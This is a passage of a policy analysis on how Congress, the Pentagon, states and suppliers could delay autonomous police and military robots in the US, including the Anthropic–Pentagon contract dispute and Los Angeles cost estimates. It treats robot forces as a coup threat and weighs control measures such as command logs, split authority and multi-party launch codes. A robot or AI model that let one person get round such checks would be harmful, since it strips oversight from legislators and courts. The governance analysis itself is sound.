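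The robot listing pushes companies to manufacture in the United States. K&L Gates describes the approval process as a way to help producers move their factories there, and Techdirt quotes The Verge's finding that the application has questions about manufacturing but none about security. If the policy works, the United States will have a large robot industry, and the listing will no longer delay deployment.

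A rough calculation shows how long that might take. If two countries' output doubles at the same rate, the smaller producer reaches the larger one's present output after:

lag = doubling time × log₂(larger output ÷ smaller output)

If China makes 95% of the world's humanoid robots and the United States makes the other 5%, which overstates the US share, Chinese output is 19 times as large. The United States is then just over four years behind if output doubles every year, and just over two if it doubles every six months, as humanoid production recently has.

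Even these figures probably overstate the time gained. The ban attracts investment to American factories, and a government needs only enough robots to replace its own enforcers, not as many as China makes. If American factories could already meet that demand, the ban would gain no time. It could gain more time if the factories still depended on scarce foreign gears and motors.

A domestic industry would also be easier for a president to control. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to fill its orders before other customers' orders. A country that depended on foreign robots would keep needing parts and updates from abroad, which could restrain a leader planning a coup. But that dependence would also give a foreign government power over the country's police, and few legislators would accept it as a safeguard.

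An import rule meant to delay deployment would cover robots based on what they can do, regardless of where they were made. Congress could bar the sale of any robot built to use force on people until it had passed specified tests, and apply the same rule to federal buyers. The FCC cannot do this through the Covered List, because it can add equipment to the list only when national security officials in the executive branch direct it to.

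## Who could impose a delay on the national government

Other agencies that could limit federal robots often share the FCC's dependence on the executive branch. The president directs the officials who would write the limits and commands the soldiers and federal agents who would use the robots, so a delay would have to restrain the person best placed to order it. A president with no wish to seize power could order a delay quickly, but a successor could cancel it just as quickly.

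Congress, the states and private suppliers can also try to slow the federal government. Their limits differ a lot in how they end:

| Limit on federal robots | How it ends |
|---|---|
| Presidential order or Pentagon directive | The president or defence officials rewrite it |
| Condition on one year's funding | It lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Permanent federal law | Congress repeals it |
| State law | It does not bind federal forces in the first place |
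| Supplier's refusal | The supplier gives in, or the government buys elsewhere |

### The Pentagon's own rule

The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, explains that this standard does not require a person to control each shot. A commander can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. So the directive allows autonomous coercive systems that pass its reviews.

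An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before anyone uses it in operations. Both times, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it. The under secretary for research must also approve its development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve its use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

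All of these officials work for the president, so although they might hold back a robot that keeps shooting the wrong people, they would find it hard to hold one back out of distrust of the president's motives. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, described the tests in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical limit and allow someone to stop them. A robot that obeyed one person perfectly could still do well on such tests. The directive also covers only the Defense Department, not ICE.

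The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

One aim of the memorandum is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Such systems would help against a rebellious colonel or a company that hid a secret loyalty in its software. But the president is at the top of that chain, and Forethought's main safeguard is a robot that puts the law first.

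Officials can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though Congress has made them report more about it:

- Since the defence bill for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon has had to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.
- The 2025 bill added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.
- The 2026 bill added written notice within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason and the expected duration.

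These reports can reach Congress after the decision they describe, which may be too late to stop a coup, since a coup can be over in a day. They are more useful for spotting a slow build-up, but a waiver with no end date could last for years without prompting another notice. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring regular updates on such waivers. The public learns less than Congress does. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review.

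The current leadership also shows little interest in waiting. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Congress and the money

The government may spend only what Congress appropriates, so Congress can bar the Pentagon from spending money on a particular activity. From 2011, Congress repeatedly used such bans to stop presidents from moving detainees from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. Barack Obama wanted to close the prison but left office without doing so.

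Congress can also ban products. The 2019 defence bill effectively stopped the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 bill bans AI from DeepSeek. Congress could similarly ban the government from buying autonomous coercive systems for domestic use.

Either chamber of Congress can block a robot programme that needs new funding by refusing to approve it, and the president cannot veto a refusal. But that funding comes in the same bill as soldiers' pay, and few legislators would hold up the bill over one type of robot. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion that invests heavily in drones. The Pentagon may also be able to pay for a small programme from a broad account.

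A president can also redirect money that Congress approved for other purposes. In 2019, Congress refused most of the funding that Trump wanted for a border wall, so he declared a national emergency and redirected $3.6 billion from military construction. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. A spending condition on robots should therefore cover money from any source, including transfers and emergency funds.

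### The autonomous weapons rules proposed in 2026

The annual defence bill is the likeliest place for a federal limit, because Congress passes one nearly every year whatever else it fails to do. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes what it would require:

- Operators must be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and shut them down.
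- The weapons must record the data and logic they use to select targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office must check that they work in realistic conditions.
- The department must keep a record of failures and near misses.
- AI may not take the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so officials could no longer abolish it on their own. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the reviews.

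The House version has less detail. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify which commanders or operators authorised, supervised and ended each use of force. This record would be more useful to anyone worried about a coup, because investigators could use it to identify who sent a robot, while the Senate's log would help them understand why the robot picked a target. Congress could easily adopt both.

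Neither version aims to delay deployment. The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee, its bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The testing requirement might slow some weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office by two-thirds. The smaller office could take longer to review weapons, or it could let them through with little scrutiny.

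Still, the political support for the Senate language is more encouraging than the language itself. It mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes much of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Both parties seem willing to require human responsibility for autonomous weapons. They have agreed on less about what the government may do at home. Liang notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democrats' bills.

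ARI, an advocacy group outside Congress, has asked for a more exact rule that would give operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills someone, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence, such as shooting down missiles. Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious mistake, but it is not enough to meaningfully refuse an order. At that pace, an operator could approve 720 attacks an hour. Robots facing a crowd rarely need to act so fast, so a domestic rule could require a wait of minutes and a second person's agreement.

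The 2026 defence bill, now law, requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but "major" means at least 500 users a year. A program that let a dozen officers command ten thousand robots might not count. Basumallik and colleagues point out more generally that the most powerful systems may have few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the 2027 defense authorization bill by mid-October. Congress was still debating the bill in early December. If it does not finish before the new Congress meets in January, legislators will have to start again.

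### A new Congress and the president's veto

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings, demand documents and decide what goes into the defence bill. But Trump can veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require Republican votes.

Congress can override a veto of the defence bill. After Trump vetoed the 2021 bill in December 2020, the House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13 to override him. But that bill was popular for many reasons, and negotiators might drop a robot clause that the president strongly opposed.

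The veto also affects how Congress should write a delay. If a law lets the president deploy autonomous police and military robots at home unless Congress objects, the president can veto the objection under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in INS v. Chadha. With every member voting, 34 senators or 146 House members would be enough to uphold that veto. If the law instead forbids deployment until Congress approves it, the president needs a majority in both chambers. The second version is far stronger, but it has to get past a possible veto once to become law, so the best time to pass it is under a president who does not expect to need the robots.

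Legislators also have a reason to act soon. ARI argues that military programmes gain supporters as contracts grow and that armed forces come to depend on the equipment they have.

The Senate can also refuse to confirm senior officers, and the president cannot veto that refusal. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January and want the command to begin operating by October 2027. The new Senate will probably vote on the nominee. Before confirming anyone, senators could demand a public commitment on domestic use and regular reports on how many machines one officer can control. Such a promise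 would be hard to enforce, and an acting commander could do much of the work while senators held out.

An inactive Congress may not slow the executive. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, according to Vincent, but the two officials running the project wrote in the same memo that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth's stated purpose is to get cheap drones into combat units quickly, and nothing suggests a domestic purpose. But Forethought recommends dividing command over the military's robots, and a single headquarters would make that harder.

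### Soldiers and robots at home

Congress already restricts the domestic use of troops. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. It applies to "any part of" the Army and the other services, which presumably includes their robots.

The largest exception is the Insurrection Act. It lets the president send troops to put down a rebellion, or to enforce federal law when the ordinary courts cannot, and gives the president wide discretion to decide whether those conditions exist. The 1878 law also does not cover ICE or other civilian agencies, or the National Guard while a governor commands it. Only federal prosecutors can bring charges under it, and they answer to the attorney general, whom the president can fire.

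Courts can step in, though often slowly. Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025, and a federal judge ruled on 2 September that the administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act. An appeals court then paused the ruling. That December, the Supreme Court left in place an order blocking a Guard deployment in the Chicago area. Human soldiers can hear about such a ruling and start to doubt their orders, but a robot force would keep going unless its software took the ruling into account or somebody switched it off.

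These laws restrict what troops may do at home, regardless of their equipment. Congress could also bar every federal agency from using autonomous coercive systems against people inside the United States, even under the Insurrection Act, until Congress has approved the safeguards. The president could still send human soldiers to a real rebellion. The armed forces could still use robots abroad, which should reduce opposition from people worried about military rivals.

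The weakness of a ban on domestic missions is that the army could still legally keep thousands of such robots at bases in Virginia. The ban itself would not deter a president planning a coup. It would work mainly because the people who load, launch and maintain the robots would know that a domestic mission was illegal and could refuse to take part. That protection would be mostly gone once a handful of loyal officers could launch the whole force. Congress could make this protection last longer by limiting how many of the robots the military keeps in the country, or by requiring codes held by several officials in different branches of government to operate them there.

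### Why states cannot do it

State and city laws can bar local police from using armed robots, but they cannot bind federal forces. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and since McCulloch v. Maryland in 1819, the Supreme Court has held that states may not obstruct the federal government's lawful operations. State prosecutors can sometimes charge federal officers who act well outside the law, but they generally cannot punish officers for carrying out lawful duties in a way the state has banned.

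Even a state's rules for its own National Guard would stop applying if the president took the units into federal service.

States can still make a federal robot force less useful. They can refuse to let their police help with a federal operation, because the Supreme Court does not allow the federal government to conscript state officers. They can also keep robots out of their police departments, which would leave fewer for a president to borrow or seize. A president with a small robot force would then need the cooperation of many human enforcers who do not work for the federal government.

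### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can refuse to sell, or sell only under certain conditions. The clearest test so far involves Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The terms prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

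In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. What followed is laid out in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, and in news reports on the two lawsuits:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
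| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California sides with Anthropic in an early ruling |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | The California judge rules a parallel designation unlawful |
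| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the designation before it, 2 to 1 |

The "supply chain risk" label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems and from the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that officials had typically used the label against companies from rival countries such as China. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

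The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about how Claude would be used than about who should set the limits. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes and argued that existing law and policy already covered them. Defence officials can reasonably object to a private company deciding what an elected government's army may do, but Pentagon policy is a weak substitute for a contract because the Pentagon can change it on its own.

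The courts reached different results because Anthropic challenged designations made under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights by punishing a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported a Pentagon official's response that the company was still designated.

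The Washington court's ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was considering further review.

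Under this reasoning, if a company programmed its robots to refuse unlawful orders and the Pentagon had not agreed to it, officials could treat the refusals as the risk that the court described. The ruling did not address orders to stage a coup, and a court might see those differently. Still, a supplier would be much safer if Congress had required the safeguard.

### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible. In the letter, they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

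No signatory is publicly known to have mounted a weapon on its own robots. But in May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a robot dog that carried a rifle, and outside observers said the robot was probably made by Unitree. The company denied selling to the Chinese military. The identification and the denial could both be true, since an army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer and attach the gun itself. If so, Unitree did not arm the robot, and the pledge did not prevent the army from doing so.

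The pledge cost its signatories much less than Anthropic's refusal cost Anthropic. They were selling robots mostly for research, inspection and warehouses, and none is known to have given up a $200 million military contract to sign it. Because the pledge has been easy to keep so far, their record doesn't show what they would do if an army offered them a very large order. Skydio has already backed away from its own promise where the military is concerned.

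In principle, Anthropic's limits were also easier to enforce than a robot maker's, because they were contract terms with a particular customer and the company could stop serving that customer if it broke them. A robot maker that learns someone has mounted a rifle on one of its robot dogs may be able to withhold updates and repairs, but the robot will probably keep working.

### When a competitor will sell

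Hours after the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. The opinion piece *When AI goes to war* (Sinha, 2026) describes OpenAI's limits as similar on paper to Anthropic's. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, the company controls the safety layers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. Canadian Lawyer, however, reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI gave in to the Pentagon's demands.

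The cloud condition offers some protection on a battlefield, where a drone that loses its connection would also lose the model. It offers less at home, because a robot in Chicago would usually have a good signal. The company could cut off an illegal operation there, but only if it found out in time and was willing to defy the government.

The 180-day removal order gives a rough idea of how much time one refusal can gain. If the Pentagon expected to replace Claude throughout its systems within six months, the refusal would probably delay a robot project that relied on Claude by about six months at most, and by less if a competitor's model was already installed. Anthropic's refusal may not have delayed fully autonomous weapons at all, since the Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for them.

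A refusal to supply AI stops a project only if every capable supplier refuses. Suppose four companies could supply good enough AI, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With eight companies, it falls to 17%. The government could also adapt a model whose weights are freely available, without needing the developer's agreement.

Sinha argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic shows other AI companies that they must comply or leave the market, which would make a second refusal less likely. But the dispute may also have strengthened support for legal limits. It drew attention to Directive 3000.09, and within four months several senators had introduced bills on autonomous weapons, although the war with Iran was also raising questions about military AI.

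A refusal can also matter when nobody else can provide what the supplier sells. A company with a one-year lead in software for controlling large groups of robots could delay their deployment by up to a year by refusing to sell it. It might achieve more by selling the software only with command logs and divided control, if the buyer could not get comparable software without them. Its bargaining power would last only as long as its lead, and the government might use emergency powers to compel the company to sell.

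Boston Dynamics has responded to competition by asking legislators to set the same rules for every company. The Massachusetts bill it supports would stop rivals from winning civilian customers by offering a gun mount, but would still let them sell armed robots to the military. Some competitors are willing to do so. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign the 2022 letter against arming robots, showed a robot dog with a rifle at an Army trade show in 2021.

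## Public-safety benefits lost by waiting

Whoever imposes a delay, some officers and suspects may be hurt during it whom a robot would have kept safe. A rough estimate of that loss is:

L = Y × N × s × h × r

Y is the number of years police go without the robot, N is the number of relevant incidents a year, and s is the share of those incidents in which the robot could have taken an officer's place. h is the average number of serious harms in such an incident, and r is the proportion of those harms the robot would prevent. If robots lead police to use more force, r can be negative.

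Y depends on what the law forbids. Police already have remote-controlled robots that release tear gas, so a ban on all armed robots loses benefits from its first day, while a ban on autonomous coercive systems loses none until such systems work. In the earlier example of a nine-year ban ending in 2036, with AI ready in 2032, banning all armed robots loses nine years of benefits and banning autonomous coercive systems loses at most four.

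### What a narrow ban leaves alone

Most of the uses that police describe as life-saving need neither a weapon nor a robot that decides for itself to use force.

| Use | Needs a weapon? | Needs autonomy in using force? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb disposal | No, apart from a tool to disable the bomb | No | Long experience |
| Watching and talking to a barricaded suspect | No | No | Police opinion |
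| Forcing a barricaded suspect out | Yes, usually tear gas | No | Individual cases |
| Searching buildings | No | No | Police opinion |
| Sending a drone ahead of officers | No | No | Randomised trial |
| Slowing down a school shooter | Possibly, if smoke counts | No, but it may have to move by itself | Virtual-reality experiment |

New York's police have remote-controlled robots that send back video, carry two-way conversation and cross difficult ground. The NYPD (2026) says they are particularly effective for search and rescue, for evidence searches in inaccessible places, and for incidents involving hostages, barricaded suspects or hazardous material. Robot dogs do similar work but are still uncommon because they are expensive, according to CJTTEC, a US centre that evaluates police technology. Their price may be delaying their deployment more than any law.

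A narrow ban can still allow some uses of explosives. *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023) reports that police in Maine have twice sent a robot with an explosive charge to destroy property during a standoff and clear a path to the suspect. Neither blast caused serious injuries. The property exception in the Massachusetts bill would probably allow such an operation if someone's life were in danger.

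### Drones sent ahead of officers

The best evidence on any police robot concerns unarmed drones. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent 20 years as a police officer, ran the first randomised trial of drones as first responders, with police in Montgomery County, Maryland. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* gives results from 652 drone deployments between December 2025 and April 2026:

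- The median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for a patrol.
- When police sent both, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time.
- In 19.5% of deployments, or about 127, the drone's pilot decided that no officer needed to come.

A drone can watch a burglar but cannot stop one, so its arriving eight minutes sooner helps less than an officer's doing so would. The pilots' decisions to send nobody were also limited by what they could see from the air.

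Claims by police and vendors about speed are close to the trial's results. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder* reports that, according to police in Brookhaven, Georgia, their drones arrived first on 72% of calls in 2024, in an average of 70 seconds. The manufacturer Skydio says drones arrived first on 73% of calls in Los Angeles. According to an article on Police1, drones resolve 20% to 30% of calls without an officer, slightly more than in Montgomery County.

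Claims about safety have much less evidence behind them. The same Police1 article argues that drones reduce the use of force because officers know what to expect before they arrive. A drone might show, for example, that a reported gun is really a phone. This is plausible, but the Montgomery County trial did not settle it, and Mourtgos has left the question to a second study in a large city. San Francisco's police also planned a trial, in which pilots flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) lists officer safety only as a secondary outcome, and the trial covers lower-priority calls, so it will provide little evidence about armed standoffs.

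Critics have overstated their evidence too. In *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, Maftah (2026) advised Berkeley's police oversight board against buying drones, partly because of San Francisco's record in solving crimes. After San Francisco's drones arrived, the share of cases solved improved faster than before, by 0.6 percentage points for crimes with many drone flights and 5.9 points for crimes with few. But the second figure depends on arson, where the share solved rose from 9.2% to 27.1%. Without arson, improvement for crimes with few flights slowed by 0.9 points, and the comparison favours drones. Maftah does warn that the figures cannot show cause and effect.

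### Armed suspects who will not come out

An armed robot is most useful when someone with a gun refuses to leave a building. Such standoffs were the reason for the 2024 veto of AB 2681, California's proposed ban on armed robots. In *AB 2681 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) supported restrictions on these robots in principle but wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects, to "drive these suspects into the open or protect officers from dangerous suspects".

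Police groups had objected that the bill made no exception for them, according to Audacy. The bill did have exceptions for explosives and property, but it did not permit police to use a robot against a person. Newsom gave no figures on how often police use robots this way or how those incidents end.

In 2024, a man locked himself in a Texas hotel room and fired at officers, so the SWAT team sent in a bomb-squad robot. He shot at it and threw a sheet over it, but the robot got free, released tear gas and pinned him down. No officer had to enter the line of fire, according to Built In. A Massachusetts bill would forbid both the tear gas and the pinning, while a ban on autonomous force would allow them as long as an operator ordered each step.

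Police can sometimes end an armed standoff without using a robot or shooting anyone. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Los Angeles Police Department Special Weapons and Tactics Operations* (2026) describes a man who shot his neighbour in June 2025, barricaded himself at home and fired three rounds at SWAT officers. The officers stayed behind cover, held their fire and put six small canisters of chemical agent into the house, and he surrendered. In a 2021 case, however, a barricaded man shot and injured an officer, and police then killed him, according to the LAPD (2022). If a robot had been in that officer's place, the officer and the man might both have been unharmed.

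An armed robot could not prevent most deaths at standoffs. An older LAPD inquiry counted 134 deaths in 3,371 SWAT activations. Eighty were suicides, and patrol officers killed 22 people before SWAT arrived. SWAT officers killed suspects in 31 incidents, and these are the deaths an armed robot is most likely to affect. When a person is suicidal, a robot that delivers a phone or relays a negotiator's voice may be more useful than one that carries gas.

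Police and civil liberties groups also disagree about who has to prove what. According to the California Senate Republican Caucus, California's police chiefs argued in 2026 that legislators should have concrete evidence of unacceptable risk before they take away a less-lethal tool, in this case wearable shock devices. ACLU California Action (2024) called armed robots "unnecessary and dangerous" in response to the robot veto. Neither side has much data on robots, and Carpenter reports that no federal agency tracks how often police use robots to kill or injure people.

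### A robot against a school shooter

The largest claimed benefit comes from a virtual-reality experiment. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) asked 150 men from a university to play a school shooter in a simulated Columbine High School. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as he could. In most versions, simulated robots tried to get in his way, using camera footage to predict where he would be five seconds later. Robots that drove up to him with a siren, flashing lights and smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot.

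Smoke seems to account for much of the robot's effect. Adding only lights and a siren to the robot did not change the number of victims by a statistically significant amount, but adding smoke as well did. The result also depends on the generous assumptions that the cameras always locate the shooter and that the robot moves 30% faster than he walks. The players resembled real school shooters in age and sex, but they risked nothing by ignoring the robot.

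If the effect is real, delay could do serious harm, because SWAT teams usually arrive too late for a mass shooting, while a robot already in the building could respond in time. But this robot has no gun and does not restrain anyone. A law could let robots move by themselves, block a corridor and release harmless smoke while still forbidding them to injure or seize people. The Massachusetts bill should explicitly permit this, because a prosecutor might otherwise argue that the smoke device is designed to incapacitate.

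### Safer for officers, easier to use

Police might use force more readily if no officer has to take a risk. Kristian (2020), in *Bad Cop, No Robot*, compares robots with SWAT teams, which police introduced for hostage-takings, barricades and riots but came to use mostly for other work, especially drug raids. She also accepts that robots could lead police to use less force, since an officer who is not in danger has less reason to shoot. Welinder, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, similarly argues that police may not need deadly force because a robot makes the threat less immediate.

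Los Angeles shows that SWAT teams do not have to spread into routine work. In 2024 its SWAT supervisors turned down 196 of 320 requests for the team, and the team served only 14 of the roughly 1,500 warrants the supervisors reviewed. Several commanders must approve each deployment. A rule that made robots equally hard to obtain might prevent much of the overuse Kristian fears, though a cheap robot in every patrol car would be harder to ration than a team of about 50 officers.

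Research on other police equipment gives some reason to doubt that safer tools make officers safer:

- Mummolo, a Princeton researcher, found no detectable benefit from SWAT teams for officer safety or violent crime, on average.
- Masera, in *Police safety, killings by the police*, used the rules that determine which departments receive military equipment to estimate its effects. Each year, militarisation led to 64 more killings by police, 12,440 more assaults on officers and 2,653 more injuries to officers.
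- Podratsky, in a student thesis, found that officers' injuries from unarmed assaults fell by 38% when departments gave Tasers to a select group. When all patrol officers could have one, the benefit disappeared.

None of these studies covers robots, which, unlike rifles and armoured vehicles, can keep officers away from danger altogether. The Taser result is the most relevant, but it comes from a student thesis, which is weak evidence. It suggests that a few robots with trained specialists might bring most of the safety benefit. A few robots would also be much less useful than a large number for replacing human enforcers.

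Robots can also do harm without firing weapons. Maftah reports that San Francisco flew 78% of its drone missions for property crimes rather than emergencies, and also flew drones over its Pride celebrations. Flights were concentrated in neighbourhoods with many poor and minority residents. A ban on weapons or autonomous force would not prevent any of this surveillance.

Less-lethal weapons also carry risks. Chemical agents can start fires, so Los Angeles SWAT officers check with firefighters before using them. An operator watching through a camera could miss a child in the next room or gas the wrong flat.

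### A worked count for Los Angeles

Los Angeles publishes enough figures to estimate roughly what a large police department would lose under a ban on all armed robots. SWAT officers went out on 124 calls in 2024. Jany (2022), in *No culture of violence in SWAT, LAPD review finds*, reports that they used no force in 1,245 of 1,350 incidents between 2012 and 2022, which leaves 105 with some force. The inspector general counts 17 uses of deadly force in that period, while Jany gives 20 on-duty shootings. Officers were injured in three cases.

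In the table, a serious harm means a use of deadly force or a case in which officers were injured.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAT call-outs a year | 124 | 124 | 124 | Count for 2024 |
| Call-outs with any force (7.8%) | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | Rate for 2012–2022 |
| Share in which an armed robot could replace the officer | 20% | 50% | 80% | Assumption |
| Such incidents a year | 1.9 | 4.8 | 7.7 | Calculation |
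| Serious harms per incident | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | About 20 harms in 105 incidents, assumed to be spread evenly |
| Reduction in harm | 10% | 40% | 80% | Assumption |
| Serious harms prevented a year | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Calculation |

Nobody has measured how much robots reduce harm at standoffs, so the middle figure is close to the results for Tasers and for the virtual school robot. On these assumptions, armed robots would prevent one police shooting or officer injury in Los Angeles about every two and a half years, with a range from one every 26 years to slightly more than one a year. A nine-year ban would mean three or four more such harms in the city, with a range from less than one to 11.

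Los Angeles has about one-ninetieth of the US population. If the rest of the country had the same rates, a national ban would lead to about 35 more serious harms a year, with a range of 3 to 110. The true figure could be higher, because many departments have less training than Los Angeles and may use force more often.

A ban only on autonomous force would lose almost none of these benefits, since an operator could control every robot in the table. Supporters of delay can therefore avoid most of the measurable loss by allowing small numbers of remote-controlled robots at standoffs.

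The estimate leaves out most police shootings. KFI AM 640's *LAPD Releases 2022 Use of Force Year-End Review Report* (2023) gives 31 for that year, and SWAT usually accounts for about two. If drones with Tasers could reach a tenth of the other 29 in time and reduce the harm by 40%, they would prevent about 1.2 more shootings a year, which would quadruple the middle estimate. Drones are most likely to help when the suspect has no gun, as in about 13 of the 31 cases. But many shootings are over within minutes, and even the drones in Montgomery County typically took more than four minutes to arrive.

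The benefit could disappear if officers used force more often. If having a robot led SWAT officers to use force in 12% of call-outs instead of 8%, there would be five more uses of force a year. Most would probably be minor, but if each had an 8% chance of causing serious harm, the middle estimate of the benefit would fall to zero.

Los Angeles could replace some of these assumptions with data. SWAT officers already record the chemical agents, less-lethal weapons and specialised equipment they use at each incident. If they also recorded whether a robot or an officer delivered the force, researchers could compare the two in similar standoffs within a few years, though a single city would have too few shootings for a firm answer.

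## Military costs and the rivalry with China

The costs of delay counted so far are shootings and injuries that a police robot might have prevented. A delay that also covers the armed forces could lose a war, or force a government to give in to a rival to avoid one. Three policies carry very different amounts of this risk:

- a ban on using autonomous coercive systems against people inside the country, which leaves the armed forces free to own as many as they like;
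- a cap on how many of these systems the forces keep at home bases, or on how autonomously the systems may operate there;
- a general slowing of military robotics, at home and abroad.

The domestic ban would reduce American military power very little, because the US army expects to fight overseas. The government could no longer send robots against a rebellion, but an exception for foreign troops would let it use them against an invasion. American robot makers would lose little business. ICE's $1.3 million order for robot dogs is less than 0.01 per cent of the $16.9 billion that the Pentagon wants to spend on buying uncrewed systems in fiscal year 2027.

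Such a ban is harder to write for Ukraine, Taiwan or Poland, because they would fight an invader on their own soil. The law there would have to depend on whom the robots target, and a government could get around it by calling protesters foreign agents.

The cost of the other two policies depends on what armies already have and how much robots matter in battle.

### Robots in current wars

Ukraine uses ground robots on a larger scale than in any earlier war. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that its forces logged 31,398 missions with them in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Russian attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots carry supplies in and wounded soldiers out. The vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. Units earn points for each logged mission and can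 spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to record every mission, but better record-keeping is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise.

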